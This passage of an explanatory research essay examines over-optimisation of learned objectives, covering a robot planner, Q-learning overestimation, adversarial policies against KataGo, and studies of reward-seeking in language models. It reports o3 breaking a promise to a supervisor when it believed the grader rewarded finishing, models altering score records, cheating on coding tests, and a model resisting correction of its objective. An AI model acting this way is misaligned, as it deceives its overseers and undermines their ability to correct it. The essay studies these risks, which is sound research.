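Random choice would find the best of eight plans 12.5% of the time. The model found it about twice as often when the plans were recorded actions, but no more often than chance when the search had optimised the plans against it. This may be partly because the optimised plans were all about equally good and so hard to rank, but that wouldn't explain why their average optimism was 17.4. The optimised plans still worked better in practice than the recorded ones, which nobody had chosen with the current goal in mind.

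Liu and colleagues built their remedy on this difference. The proposer suggests plans, and the planner can refine them with a few gradient steps, with a penalty for moving far from the original suggestions. The unchanged world model then picks one. The table shows the results on the standard maze tasks, averaged over three world models.

| Planner | Success | Computation per attempt (trillion operations) |
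|---|---|---|
| Original gradient search | 67.6% | 131.0 |
| One proposal, no comparison | 44.7% | 0.25 |
| Model picks among proposals | 78.7% | 1.62 |
| Five refinement steps, then model picks | 89.1% | 5.11 |

On 50 new maze tasks, the version with five refinement steps succeeded 92.0% of the time, against 74.7% for the original planner. The gain didn't come from the proposer alone, because a single proposal did much worse than the original planner. The learned score was useful as long as the planner didn't optimise it too far.

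Refining for more than two steps didn't help further. With one world model and a fixed number of proposals, success was 84.0% with no refinement, 94.7% with two steps, 91.3% with ten and 90.7% with twenty. The drop from two steps to twenty is about 6 attempts out of 150, so it could be chance. Refinement may also have hurt on a task with a robot arm and a cube, where a two-level planner succeeded on every attempt without refinement but on only 92.0% with five steps. The refined version also had fewer proposals to choose from, but this probably didn't cause the drop, since a single unrefined proposal had succeeded every time.

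A wider search didn't improve the original planner either. On the world model that Liu and colleagues studied most closely, it solved 72.0% of the maze tasks on average, and 70.0% with five times as many starting plans at the lowest level. Three runs with different random starts together solved 46 of the 50 tasks, so most of the failures were avoidable. On tasks that it solved in only some runs, 2.34% of the subgoals in failed runs lay inside walls, compared with 0.89% in successful runs. A subgoal inside a wall can score well in the model's representation, but the robot can't reach it.

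### Q-learning and the cost of taking a maximum

In Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, a similar effect occurs with an exact reward and hardly any search. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward it will get if it takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. When it takes an action, it receives a reward r and arrives in a new state s′. It then moves its estimate towards

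r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the actions available in s′, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. The reward r is correct, but the values of Q are estimates, and the maximum favours those that happen to be too high.

Suppose two actions are both worth exactly 0, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. Each estimate is right on average, but the larger of the two is +1 in three cases out of four and −1 in the other, so it averages 0.5. With ten such actions, the largest estimate averages 0.998. The overestimate grows with the number of actions, even though no individual estimate is less accurate.

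The inflation then compounds, because each state's target includes the maximum from the next state. If every reward is zero, for example, all the true values are zero. But if taking the maximum adds 0.5 at every step and γ = 0.9, the average estimate b settles where b = 0.9(b + 0.5), which gives b = 4.5, an error nine times the inflation added at one step.

Overestimating the values of actions can change an agent's choices only if some are overestimated more than others. *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) demonstrated this with simulated roulette. The agent could place any of 170 bets, nearly all with an expected loss of 5.3 cents per dollar, or walk away for a payoff of $0. After 100,000 rounds of updates, standard Q-learning valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67, so an agent acting on those estimates would have kept betting. Another schedule of learning rates lowered the estimates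 to about $9.60, which was still far too high. Q-learning does eventually reach the correct values in problems like this one, but 100,000 rounds were far too few.

Van Hasselt's solution keeps two sets of estimates that are trained on different experiences. It uses one set to choose the action and the other to estimate that action's value, so an overestimate in the first set doesn't inflate the result. The resulting estimate can be too low instead.

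In 2015, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver reported in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* that DQN, a system that combines Q-learning with a neural network, overestimated values in all 49 Atari games they tested. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the agent's score fell as its estimates rose sharply. In Pong, DQN overestimated slightly but still played optimally. They then tested Double DQN, which uses a slightly older copy of the network to value the actions that the current network chooses. This raised the median score from 93.5% of human level to 114.7%. Not every game improved, and the score in Centipede fell by about half.

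A smaller experiment in the same paper is closer to the case of an exact reward. The researchers gave ten actions the same true value in every state, then fitted a separate curve to each action's exact values at a few sampled states. Overestimates still occurred because taking the maximum over the actions selected errors at states with no training data. More flexible curves passed through every training point but were further off between them, which made the overestimates larger.

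Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) explain in *Deep Double Q-learning* that Double DQN still overestimates because a network and a recent copy of it tend to make the same mistakes. They trained two value functions on separate samples of experience, which reduced the overestimates and gave better scores than Double DQN in 47 of 57 games.

Recent theory describes how the inflation depends on experience and on the number of options. *ADDQ* (2025) proves that, in a simple problem with k actions and rewards with standard deviation σ, the overestimate after n episodes is at least of the order of

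σ√(k log k) / √n.

Reducing this lower limit tenfold takes a hundred times as many episodes. *QSIM* (2026) considers teams of agents, where the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. If the errors are normally distributed, the upper limit on the overestimate grows with the square root of the team's size. Lee (2026), in *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning*, derives different bounds for positive and negative errors, because taking the maximum can amplify the positive ones. These are only bounds, so positive and negative errors needn't differ this way in every run.

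People still take the maximum partly because it speeds up learning. When *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) added artificial noise to the estimates, the method that took the maximum learned faster than one that averaged over actions, but it settled on values that were too high. The averaging method was much less affected.

More data may not be enough for long tasks. *Q-learning is not yet scalable* argues that errors in the targets accumulate over the length of a task. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* tested methods that learn from fixed recordings, using up to 1,000 times the usual amount of data. Many of them levelled off well below the best possible performance, and the experiments suggested that task length was the main obstacle. This is consistent with accumulating errors, but it doesn't show that taking the maximum caused all of those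 errors.

### Go programs under deeper search

The reward in Go is exact, since a program either wins or loses. KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, learns by playing against itself. Its network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a hand-coded tree search uses both to explore possible continuations. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, compared several KataGo networks and found that in ordinary games, playing strength rises steadily with the logarithm of the number of search visits. Without search, the strongest network played at roughly the level of a weak professional, and with 512 visits it was far better than any human.

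The same researchers then trained another program to beat KataGo. Their program loses to human amateurs, but it steers games into positions that KataGo's network badly misjudges. In the games KataGo lost, its estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% until shortly before the loss became obvious. KataGo's developer later added similar positions to the training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained new opponents against the later networks (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024).

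| KataGo network | Visits per move | Games lost to the specialised opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022 | 1 million | 82% |
| 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| December 2023, after retraining | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, after retraining | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024, after further retraining | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024, after further retraining | 65,536 | 56% |

For each network, deeper search reduced the losses, the opposite of what we would expect from over-optimisation. Some losses remained even at 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The figures for 1 million and 10 million visits come from only 50 games each.

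Deeper search improved KataGo's judgement, rather than only making it harder for its opponent to predict. Wang and colleagues tested this by taking ten lost games and going back to the last position from which KataGo could still have won. It had originally chosen the wrong move in all ten, with 1,600 visits. With 5,000 visits it ranked a correct move first in two of the positions, and with 250,000 in seven.

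Search can correct the network's bad estimates in Go because it follows the actual rules of the game. If it looks far enough ahead, it reaches positions that the network evaluates correctly, or the end of the game, where the result is certain. A search that stops too early still relies on the bad estimate. In the games KataGo lost with 10 million visits, its decisive mistake came an average of 8.4 moves before the consequences, compared with 6.4 moves in games with much less search.

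The robot's planner had no such source of correction, because every future it evaluated came from the same learned model. More search produced more predictions from that model but no new information about the maze.

Retraining with the exact reward helped against the original opponent but not reliably against new ones. KataGo's developer started about 0.08% of the program's training games from the problem positions, and later raised this to a few tenths of a percent. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program that uses a transformer, a different type of network, and it lost 78% of its games to a specialised opponent at 65,536 visits. This makes it unlikely that the weakness comes from one network design. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is a cause, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never explore the positions it misjudges.

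*Search-contempt* (2025), a chess paper, describes how ordinary search during self-play can avoid positions that the network misjudges. Those positions then don't enter the training data, so the game result never corrects the error.

Deeper search also reduces errors in ordinary chess positions. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) tested whether the chess engine Leela gives a position about the same value before and after playing its own recommended move. With eight times as much search, the number of serious disagreements fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on how large a difference counted as serious.

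The Go results are therefore good evidence that a learned score can be badly wrong even when the reward is exact and the program's play is superhuman. They are weak evidence that a program's own search will find the errors, because the opponent did much of the searching. An opponent exploiting such errors is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, and a model that plans without an opponent might never come across these positions.

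### How much of this applies to a learned optimiser?

In all three cases, a score that worked well in familiar conditions was wrong elsewhere, and choosing the highest-scoring option could turn its errors into overconfidence. This overconfidence can also arise in a learned optimiser, because it doesn't depend on whether the search was programmed or learned. If a network takes the maximum over noisy internal scores, its forecasts will be too high for the same reason that Q-learning's estimates are. The normal-error calculation showed the same inflation, but the true value kept rising in that case.

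The size of the effect in the robot's planner can't be used to predict its size in other networks. The planner stopped improving after about 10 steps because of the particular errors in its world model, and another network's internal objective might stay reliable for many more steps or for fewer. Extra search helped the Sokoban network.

Another difference is that these learned scores were forecasts of where the robot would end up, how much reward an agent would collect, or who would win, whereas a learned optimiser's internal objective may not be a forecast of the training reward at all. Suppose KataGo had learned to value capturing stones for its own sake, instead of winning. Deeper search would help it predict captures more accurately and capture more stones, but it would still sacrifice games to get them. The improvement with search in Go is therefore reassuring about errors in a model's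 forecasts but not about errors in its goals.

The closest comparison for language models is with the different ways the robot's planner used its score. A model that writes several plans in its usual style and chooses one is like the planner that picked among proposals, where optimism averaged only 1.2. A model that keeps revising a single plan to raise the rating it gives that plan is more like the gradient search, where optimism averaged 17.4. If the comparison holds, the number of revisions could matter more than the number of plans.

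## Do more capable models learn the right objective before they can exploit a wrong one?

The robot's planner kept the same learned score however long it searched. But both the objective and the search can change between generations of models. If newer models learn more accurate objectives quickly enough, the damage calculated for a fixed error may never occur.

A developer can make a model more capable in two ways. The first is to train a larger model or use better training data, which may change the model's objective as well as its skill. The second is to give a finished model more time and better tools, which leaves its objective unchanged, so only new training can make the objective more accurate.

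### The safe margin of error

One informal model treats this as a race between learning the right objective and becoming able to exploit a wrong one. It starts from a theorem about incomplete objectives. Suppose people value several things, an AI system's objective counts only some of them, and the system can trade them all off freely under a limited budget. The system will then push everything its objective omits to the lowest possible level, because resources spent there do not advance that objective.

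The assumption that the system can trade things off freely is doubtful. Suppose a system manages a farm, and its objective includes yield and income but omits soil quality and clean water. With ordinary methods, good yields need decent soil, so the system looks after the soil without valuing it. A more capable system might find a way to grow crops in ruined soil. Including soil quality in the objective would have kept it safe for longer, because methods that improve yield, income and soil but still pollute the water are harder to find.

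At each level of capability, therefore, an objective can be wrong by some amount and still lead to roughly the results people want. This margin shrinks as the system gets better at separating things that normally go together, but the error may shrink too, as systems get better at learning what people value. The outcome depends on which shrinks faster, and the model doesn't predict that.

People usually apply this model to errors in the reward. To include learned objectives, write m for the safe margin, r for the error in the reward and i for the further error that training adds between the reward and the internal objective. If the errors simply add up, results stay acceptable as long as

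r + i ≤ m, or equivalently r ≤ m − i.

With m = 0.10 and i = 0.15, the error in the reward would have to be −0.05 or lower. No reward can have a negative error, so even a perfect one isn't good enough. The model allows for a negative margin because of learned optimisers and situations unlike those in training. A negative margin means that developers can't fix the problem by improving the reward, because the remaining error is somewhere else. It doesn't mean that a competent system with exactly the right objective would do harm.

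The margin doesn't have to shrink to zero. Suppose the fertiliser model learns the objective U(x) = x − q·x²/20, where q = 1 is correct and q = 0 means "more is better". It applies 10/q units, or all the fertiliser available if that is less, and results are at least as good as in training when it applies between 8 and 12. While no more than 12 units are available, any q from 0 to 1 is safe. Once more is available, q has to be at least 0.83. This requirement never gets stricter, because the model still stops at 10/q units, which is about 11 when q = 0.9. A developer who got q within 17% of the right value would therefore have a model that stayed safe however much fertiliser became available. The farm manager is in a worse position, because each improvement in its methods might expose another omission in its objective.

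At every level of capability that developers deploy, not just the final one, a model also has to learn the right objective before it can exploit a wrong one. Once a model is finished, i is fixed, but m can only shrink as the model gets more time and tools.

### Larger networks

Hubinger and colleagues call large model capacity "both a blessing and a curse". A network that is too small to represent the right objective can at best approximate it, and a larger one can come closer. But a larger network can also represent more algorithms, which makes training more likely to find one that searches. Greater capacity can therefore reduce the error in an internal objective while making the model more likely to have one. Hubinger and colleagues say they don't know how capacity affects other kinds of misalignment, such as deceptive alignment.

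Small networks aren't reliably free of search either, because limited room favours compact procedures such as search.

Extra capacity fixes only the errors caused by a model being too small. The fertiliser model could have been ten times larger and still learned "more is better", because that objective earned the maximum reward in training. When several objectives fit the training data, size would help only if larger networks tended to learn the right one.

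Hubinger and colleagues expected that a single network would become good at pursuing proxies before it became aligned, and the simulated mouse did learn to run to the corner before it learned to go straight to the cheese. In a more recent experiment, the order seems to have been the opposite.

### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether capable models will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving inconsistently. They ran the same model on the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

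error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the target. Variance measures how widely the results scatter around their average. Error-incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance, so it is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

On programming tasks, for example, they recorded which automatic tests the model's code passed in each run. If a test fails in a share p of runs, the error is p, the squared bias is p² and the variance is p(1 − p). If a test fails every time, all of its error is bias. If it fails in one run out of ten, the error is 0.1, of which 0.09 is variance, so error-incoherence is 90%.

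For a single test, error-incoherence is therefore 1 − p, which is the pass rate. If a model goes from failing half the time to failing a tenth of the time, it has become more reliable, but its error-incoherence has risen from 50% to 90%. Hägele and colleagues point out that a model can have a lower error and a higher error-incoherence. A rise may only mean that the model has lost its consistent mistakes faster than its random ones, though the word "incoherence" makes it easy to think the model has become more erratic.

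### Transformers that imitate an optimiser

To study learned optimisers directly, Hägele and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to copy a simple optimiser. They wanted to know whether a model becomes an effective optimiser before or after it settles on the right objective. The optimiser's task was to find the lowest point of

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b),

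where x is a list of numbers and the lowest point is at b. The matrix A determines how sharply the function curves in each direction. Its condition number was 50, meaning that the function curved 50 times as sharply in its steepest direction as in its shallowest. In two dimensions, this looks like a long, narrow valley.

A hand-written optimiser started at random points and took steps of fixed length straight downhill. The transformers learned to predict each step from the current position, with the numbers written out as digits. In the test, each transformer followed its own predictions, so an early mistake changed the position it used to predict the next step.

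Larger transformers predicted the steps better and ended up with less error. Increasing model size reduced bias much faster than variance, so most of the error that remained in the large models was variance. Error-incoherence also rose during each run, but it levelled off at a lower value in the smaller models, because they eventually failed to follow the right path and got stuck, after which they varied less. Hägele and colleagues conclude that larger models learn the correct objective faster than they learn to maintain a long, coherent sequence of actions.

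The different rates matter more over a large range of sizes. Suppose squared bias and variance both start at 1, and that squared bias falls in proportion to size while variance falls in proportion to its square root. A model 100 times larger has a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.1. Its total error has dropped from 2 to 0.11, and error-incoherence has risen from 50% to 91%. (These rates are for illustration and aren't the measured ones.)

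The experiment can't show that models generally learn the right objective before they can search effectively, though it would be very reassuring if they did. No proxy fits its training data as well as the right objective does. Every example gave the correct step from some position, and the random starting points covered many positions. The directions of the steps determine b, and also A up to an overall scale, which doesn't affect where the lowest point is. A transformer that predicts the steps accurately therefore has to behave as if it had the right objective.

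Starting every training run in the two-dimensional valley on the valley floor would make the data ambiguous. Every step would then run along the floor, so an objective that ignores height up the sides would predict them all perfectly. A model later started one unit up the steep side might never come down. That error raises the true objective by ½ × 50 = 25, while being one unit off along the floor raises it by only 0.5. A larger transformer would predict the steps along the floor more accurately, but the data would still contain nothing about the sides.

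Bias in this experiment also differs from error in an objective. The small models that got stuck were biased because they couldn't follow the path, whatever their objective was. A transformer could also learn to predict steps without representing f or comparing options, and then it wouldn't be an optimiser in the strict sense.

### Errors in language models

Hägele and colleagues ran the same analysis on Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models, generally with at least 30 attempts at each question. The tasks included repairing software and answering questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety. Variance accounted for a larger share of a model's error when the model reasoned for longer or took more actions.

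Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could have caused this. To check, they split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts were much more incoherent but about equally accurate, so the link between pass rate and error-incoherence doesn't explain the difference.

On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, they were at least as inconsistent, though this trend was noisy. As the models grew, bias fell at a similar rate on easy and hard questions, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard ones.

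From this, Hägele and colleagues predict that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, but is less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. The results count against over-optimisation over long tasks, since a model that stops working consistently towards a goal can't optimise a proxy very strongly. The models they tested date from 2025, though, and current ones can work towards a goal for much longer.

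The tasks also give a model with a strange objective little incentive to reveal it. A model whose only objective was a high score would try to answer a physics question correctly, as would one whose objective was to find the truth, so the errors of both would mostly reflect the limits of their abilities.

Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. A language model is a dynamical system, meaning that each state leads to the next by some rule, and systems that optimise one fixed objective are a vanishingly small fraction of all dynamical systems. They infer that models won't act as optimisers without considerable effort. But systems that multiply correctly are just as rare, and training produces those. Whether a model becomes an optimiser depends on what training selects for, and the Sokoban network had the main structure of its planner after about 1% of its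 training.

### Bias from the objective and bias from the specification

Hägele and colleagues split bias further:

bias = bias_mesa + bias_spec.

The first part, bias_mesa, is the average deviation of the model's behaviour from the training objective. The second, bias_spec, is the deviation of the training objective from what the designers intended. The researchers believe bias_spec was negligible in their tasks, but they worry that it would come to dominate where the objective is poorly specified, because variance and bias_mesa would both go to zero as models become more capable.

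An exact reward makes bias_spec zero, so any remaining bias is bias_mesa. Over-optimisation means that bias_mesa grows with capability instead of disappearing. As capability increases, bias_mesa can grow when measured in some situations and disappear when measured in others.

The fertiliser model shows how much. Suppose the amount its spreader applies varies slightly around the chosen amount, with a standard deviation of 1 unit, and the target is the best amount within reach.

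| Limit | Target | Average amount | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (training) | 8 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 30 | 10 | 30 | 400 | 1 | 0.2% |

The objective is the same in both rows. Tests under training conditions would suggest that the model has no systematic fault and only needs a better spreader.

Better reliability can make a wrong objective more harmful. Hägele and colleagues averaged groups of o4-mini's answers and found that variance was inversely proportional to group size, while bias stayed the same. They expect other kinds of error correction to behave similarly. An agent that checks its own work may therefore remove its random errors without getting closer to the right objective, and without those errors its search can optimise a proxy further.

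### "Get a high score" as an objective

Reward-seeking is a wrong objective that is especially hard to detect, because a model that pursues it keeps doing better as it learns more. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader, the automatic process that scores the model's outputs, and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards.

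Even when the reward is exact, a model that learns to pursue a high score may have the wrong objective. The right objective is to do whatever the reward function would rate highly. A high number in the record is only a proxy for that, because there may be other ways to produce that number.

| Action | Correct score | Recorded score |
|---|---|---|
| Apply 8 units | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Apply 10 units | 5 | 5 |
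| Apply 30 units | −15 | −15 |
| Apply nothing and alter the record | 0 | 100 |

A model whose objective is a high recorded score, and which can accurately predict how its choices are scored, chooses 10 units as soon as 10 are available. It never makes the "more is better" model's mistake of choosing 30. A developer who gradually gave the model more fertiliser and more time to think would see only good decisions. The model goes wrong when it finds that it can alter the record.

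More varied training solved the coin problem, but it doesn't solve this one. Wherever the recorded score is correct, a model whose objective is good crops and a model whose objective is a high recorded score earn the same reward by acting well. If a model tries to alter the record, fails, and correctly gets a low score, that score discourages both kinds of model from trying again. Their rewards differ only where the recorded score is wrong, and there training favours the model whose objective is a high score. In those cases the training reward is no longer exact. Højmark and colleagues similarly argue that adding situations to the training data may not remove reward-seeking, because a model that correctly anticipates its grader gives training nothing to penalise.

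Reward-seeking can also fail without tampering. There may be no grader after training, and then the objective no longer determines what the model should do. Højmark and colleagues also class a model as reward-seeking if it wants a grader's approval only as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Such a model has no reason to behave well once graders can't affect what it cares about.

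### Measuring reward-seeking

Researchers can tell whether a model follows its grader or its developers only if the model believes the two want different things. Describing this difference in the prompt is unreliable, because a capable model may recognise a test and do what it thinks the testers want. Højmark and colleagues instead trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that presented the differing preferences as fact.

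In one version, one copy of the model read documents saying that the grader preferred list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, and that users preferred ordinary loops. A second copy read documents with the preferences reversed. If the first copy uses comprehensions in a share R₁ of its programs and the second in a share R₂, then R₁ − R₂ measures how much the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. A general tendency to use comprehensions raises both shares and cancels out. The main results use the difference in log-odds, because a difference in shares can hide an effect when the rates are near 0% or 100%.

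Højmark and colleagues first tested the method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please. They then applied it to several stages of a capabilities-focused training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users, the company's leadership and an invented EU law. Comparisons that didn't involve the grader changed little, though they should have changed too if later versions had simply absorbed the documents better.

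Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and the task then turned out to be impossible without that tool.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

These figures also show that error-incoherence can reveal little about a model's goals. If a broken promise counts as the error and every run has the same chance p of one, error-incoherence is 1 − p, as for the programming tests. Two copies of the late version differed in what they had learned about the grader. The copy that had learned that the grader rewards honesty failed rarely, and its failures were 91% incoherent and looked like random slips. The copy that had learned the opposite had failures that were only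 13% incoherent.

The experiment is better evidence of a goal than the CoinRun result, because changing the model's beliefs changed its behaviour in the direction we would expect if it had that goal. It doesn't establish that the model searches over plans using one stable objective, since a learned habit of matching whatever a grader is said to like might produce the same results. The upward trend was also stronger in some evaluations than in others, and in some settings the models rarely recalled what the documents had taught them.

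The reward in that training run may also have been inexact. When a grader makes mistakes, training directly favours models that target its judgement over models that do the task as intended. Højmark and colleagues found that a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, trained to cheat on coding tests sided with the grader far more than the original did. The average gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. Some of the trend in o3 may therefore come from faults that an exact reward would not have.

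### Does varied training favour reward-seeking?

Training in diverse environments can also favour reward-seeking, even when the reward is exact. "Find out what gets a high score and do it" works in every environment, while "go right" earns reward only in games where the coin is on the right. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to argue that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and that with enough diversity it dominates by the end of training even if it is very rare at first.

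A rough count suggests why. Suppose a model spreads T attempts evenly over K environments. A habit that works in only one environment can earn reward at most T/K times. If the model uses reward-seeking reasoning in a share p of its attempts, and it always works, that reasoning earns reward pT times, and each success strengthens it in every environment. These counts are equal when K = 1/p, so reasoning that initially appears in one attempt in a thousand needs about a thousand environments to earn reward as often as the habit can. On logarithmic axes, this boundary is a straight line, and the toy model's boundary is roughly straight too.

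*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could help here, because the rough count applies equally to wanting to do each task well, which also works in every environment if the reward is exact. Variety therefore helps explain why a general objective would replace a collection of narrow ones, but not why that objective would be the score instead of the task. That may depend on which is easier for the model to represent, or on how often the training environments draw its attention to the grader.

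Reinforcement learning doesn't always increase reward-seeking. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated Højmark and colleagues' experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and found no such increase. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce one, or the effect in o3 may depend on something specific to OpenAI's training environments.

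## Would a capable model correct the errors in its own objective?

As a model gets better at predicting the world, it may discover that its internal objective doesn't match the training reward. Whether it would then change anything depends on the role the objective plays. If the objective is a value estimate, meaning a prediction of how well an option will do by some further standard the model pursues, errors in it lead to worse choices by that standard, so the model has a reason to find them and allow for them. If the objective is terminal, meaning that the model pursues it for its own sake, the mismatch is an error only by the designers' standard, and the model has no further standard that would give it a reason to correct it.

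### One behaviour with two explanations

Both kinds of model can behave identically in training. In the fertiliser example, the true value of x units is x − x²/20. Suppose one model's objective is a good crop, and it uses the amount of fertiliser as a rough guide to how good the crop will be. Another model's objective is to spread fertiliser. With 8 units available, both apply all 8 and receive a reward of 4.8.

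The first model can find its mistake without leaving the training range. Suppose it has data showing that 4 units produce a crop worth 3.2 and 8 units produce one worth 4.8. If it fits a curve of the form ax − bx² to these results, it gets a = 1 and b = 0.05, which are the true values. The curve peaks at 10 units, so the model applies 10 when 30 become available. It doesn't have to ruin a crop to learn this, although it might have to if the curve changed shape somewhere above 8.

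The second model can do the same calculation and correctly predict that 30 units will produce a crop worth −15, but it will still apply 30.

| Situation | Model that cares about the crop | Model that cares about spreading fertiliser |
|---|---|---|
| 8 units available | Applies 8 | Applies 8 |
| 30 available, effect of large doses unknown | May apply 30 | Applies 30 |
| 30 available, effect known | Applies 10 | Applies 30 |
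| Can give up one unit for a soil test | Accepts if the test is informative enough | Refuses, unless the result would help it spread more |
| Developers offer to correct its objective | Gains from a better estimate | Would spread less afterwards, so has a reason to resist |

A developer couldn't tell from a single ruined crop which model was responsible. The two models start to behave differently once they have observed the result and interpreted it correctly. From then on, greater capability reduces the first model's errors but makes the second better at achieving its objective.

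### Goodhart's Curse

The best-known argument that optimisation magnifies errors in an objective is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Goodhart's Curse*, on Arbital. It combines Goodhart's law with the optimiser's curse, a result from decision analysis. The optimiser's curse inflates Q-learning's estimates because the action with the highest estimate is likely to be one that the agent has overrated.

The curse also biases the agent towards the actions it knows least about. In one of Arbital's examples, five actions are each worth $10, and the agent's estimates of them have a standard deviation of $2. Five others are each worth −$20, with a standard deviation of $100. The highest estimate for a good action will be about $12, and there is roughly a 90% chance that at least one bad action has a higher estimate. So the agent usually loses $20, although none of its estimates is biased.

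An agent that treats its scores as estimates can do much better by trusting the noisy ones less. Suppose it initially expects actions to be worth about $0, give or take $20. The standard Bayesian correction then multiplies each precise estimate by 400/404 and each noisy one by 400/10,400. The agent now chooses a bad action only if its uncorrected estimate is above $300, and the chance of choosing one falls from 90% to about 0.2%.

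The correction works only if the agent knows how noisy its estimates are. If it thinks the standard deviation of the bad estimates is $10 when it is really $100, it multiplies them by 0.8, and the chance of choosing a bad action is back to about 89%. Arbital makes the general point that if the agent's beliefs about its own errors contain a large flaw, a wide enough search will tend to find it.

Goodhart's Curse extends this from estimates of results to definitions of a good result. Suppose people have values V and give an AI a utility function U that they hope matches V. An AI that looks for very high values of U will tend to find places where U is higher than V, even without ill will, because those places are among the ones where U is very high. A more powerful AI searches more options and so finds smaller flaws in U.

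### Treating the objective as an estimate

The obvious remedy is to build the AI so that it regards U as its current estimate of V and corrects it as it learns. Arbital's answer introduces a third quantity, T, the formal target that the AI is trying to estimate. The error in U then has two parts:

U − V = (U − T) + (T − V).

The error has two parts. The first is the AI's ignorance about its target, which shrinks as the AI learns. The second is the difference between the target and what people value, and learning more about the target does not reduce it.

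In Arbital's illustration, designers define an AI's target, human values, by reference to human brains. While the AI knows little about brains, it treats what people say and do as evidence about its target, so a warning not to kill the cat changes its estimate. Later it scans a brain in detail and works out that the definition implies giving people heroin. By then it has corrected every mistake it recognises as one, and people shouting "stop" give it no new information about its target.

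An AI that is unsure about its target can be cautious and avoid options whose value it can't estimate well. In the example, this protects people at first, but the protection depends on the AI being unsure where T and V differ, and it disappears when the AI becomes confident about T. Making the uncertainty permanent doesn't help much. If no evidence can resolve it, shouting "stop" can't change the AI's estimate. If the AI is cautious enough to avoid every possible divergence, it may never act, and its developers will be tempted to switch the caution off in cases that look safe.

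Yudkowsky was writing about mistakes in what designers specify. With an exact reward, V is the reward and there is no such mistake, but the argument still applies because training determines T, the quantity a learned optimiser is trying to estimate. If the trained model's goal is the crop, T equals V and the model's errors shrink. If its goal is to spread fertiliser, T is the amount spread. David Manheim observes that a learned optimiser can't reconsider the parameters selection gave it, and this applies most clearly to T.

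The argument doesn't establish how often T is wrong or how much harm a wrong T does. Arbital acknowledges that nobody has convincingly written out the exact conditions for Goodhart's Curse, and mentions the bell-curve case, where choosing the highest U is still the best way to get a high V. It also gives an example in which maximising the proxy destroys the goal, but maximising the goal increases the proxy somewhat. An AI that filled the world with tiny molecular smiley faces would produce an enormous number of smiles and no happiness, whereas one that made people truly happy would also produce more smiles than usual, though perhaps only one for every 10³⁰ that were possible.

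### Would a model look for its own mistakes?

Some alignment researchers think this picture misdescribes how a capable agent would make decisions. They distinguish an agent that wants high evaluations from one that wants the thing being evaluated. For example, a mother who could choose what her son cares about could make him care about doing whatever she would rate as hard work, or about working hard.

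The two versions of the boy behave alike at first. But as the first boy learns more about his mother, he discovers things that raise her rating for bad reasons. If she has a crush on the gym teacher, for example, she may rate plans that involve him slightly higher. If the boy became clever enough, he might find an argument or a string of symbols that made her give an absurdly high rating, which would be exactly what he wanted. The second boy can misjudge plans too, but he has a reason to avoid a plan that would only make him think he is working hard, because it doesn't involve any hard work.

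On this view, an agent's values guide its search and aren't the target of it. Someone deciding how to spend a day with a brother thinks of a few plans and picks the one that sounds best. They don't search every possible plan for the one they would rate highest. If they could tell that a line of thought was likely to mislead them, they would drop it. A capable agent that can reason about its own thinking should do the same, because being misled would make it worse at getting what it values.

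This doesn't make the agent immune to the optimiser's curse. The second boy might read some popular neuroscience, decide that an operation would make him more hard-working, and ask a friend to perform it. Defenders of the view accept that he could make this mistake, and claim only that he won't make it especially often, because he isn't looking for plans that fool him.

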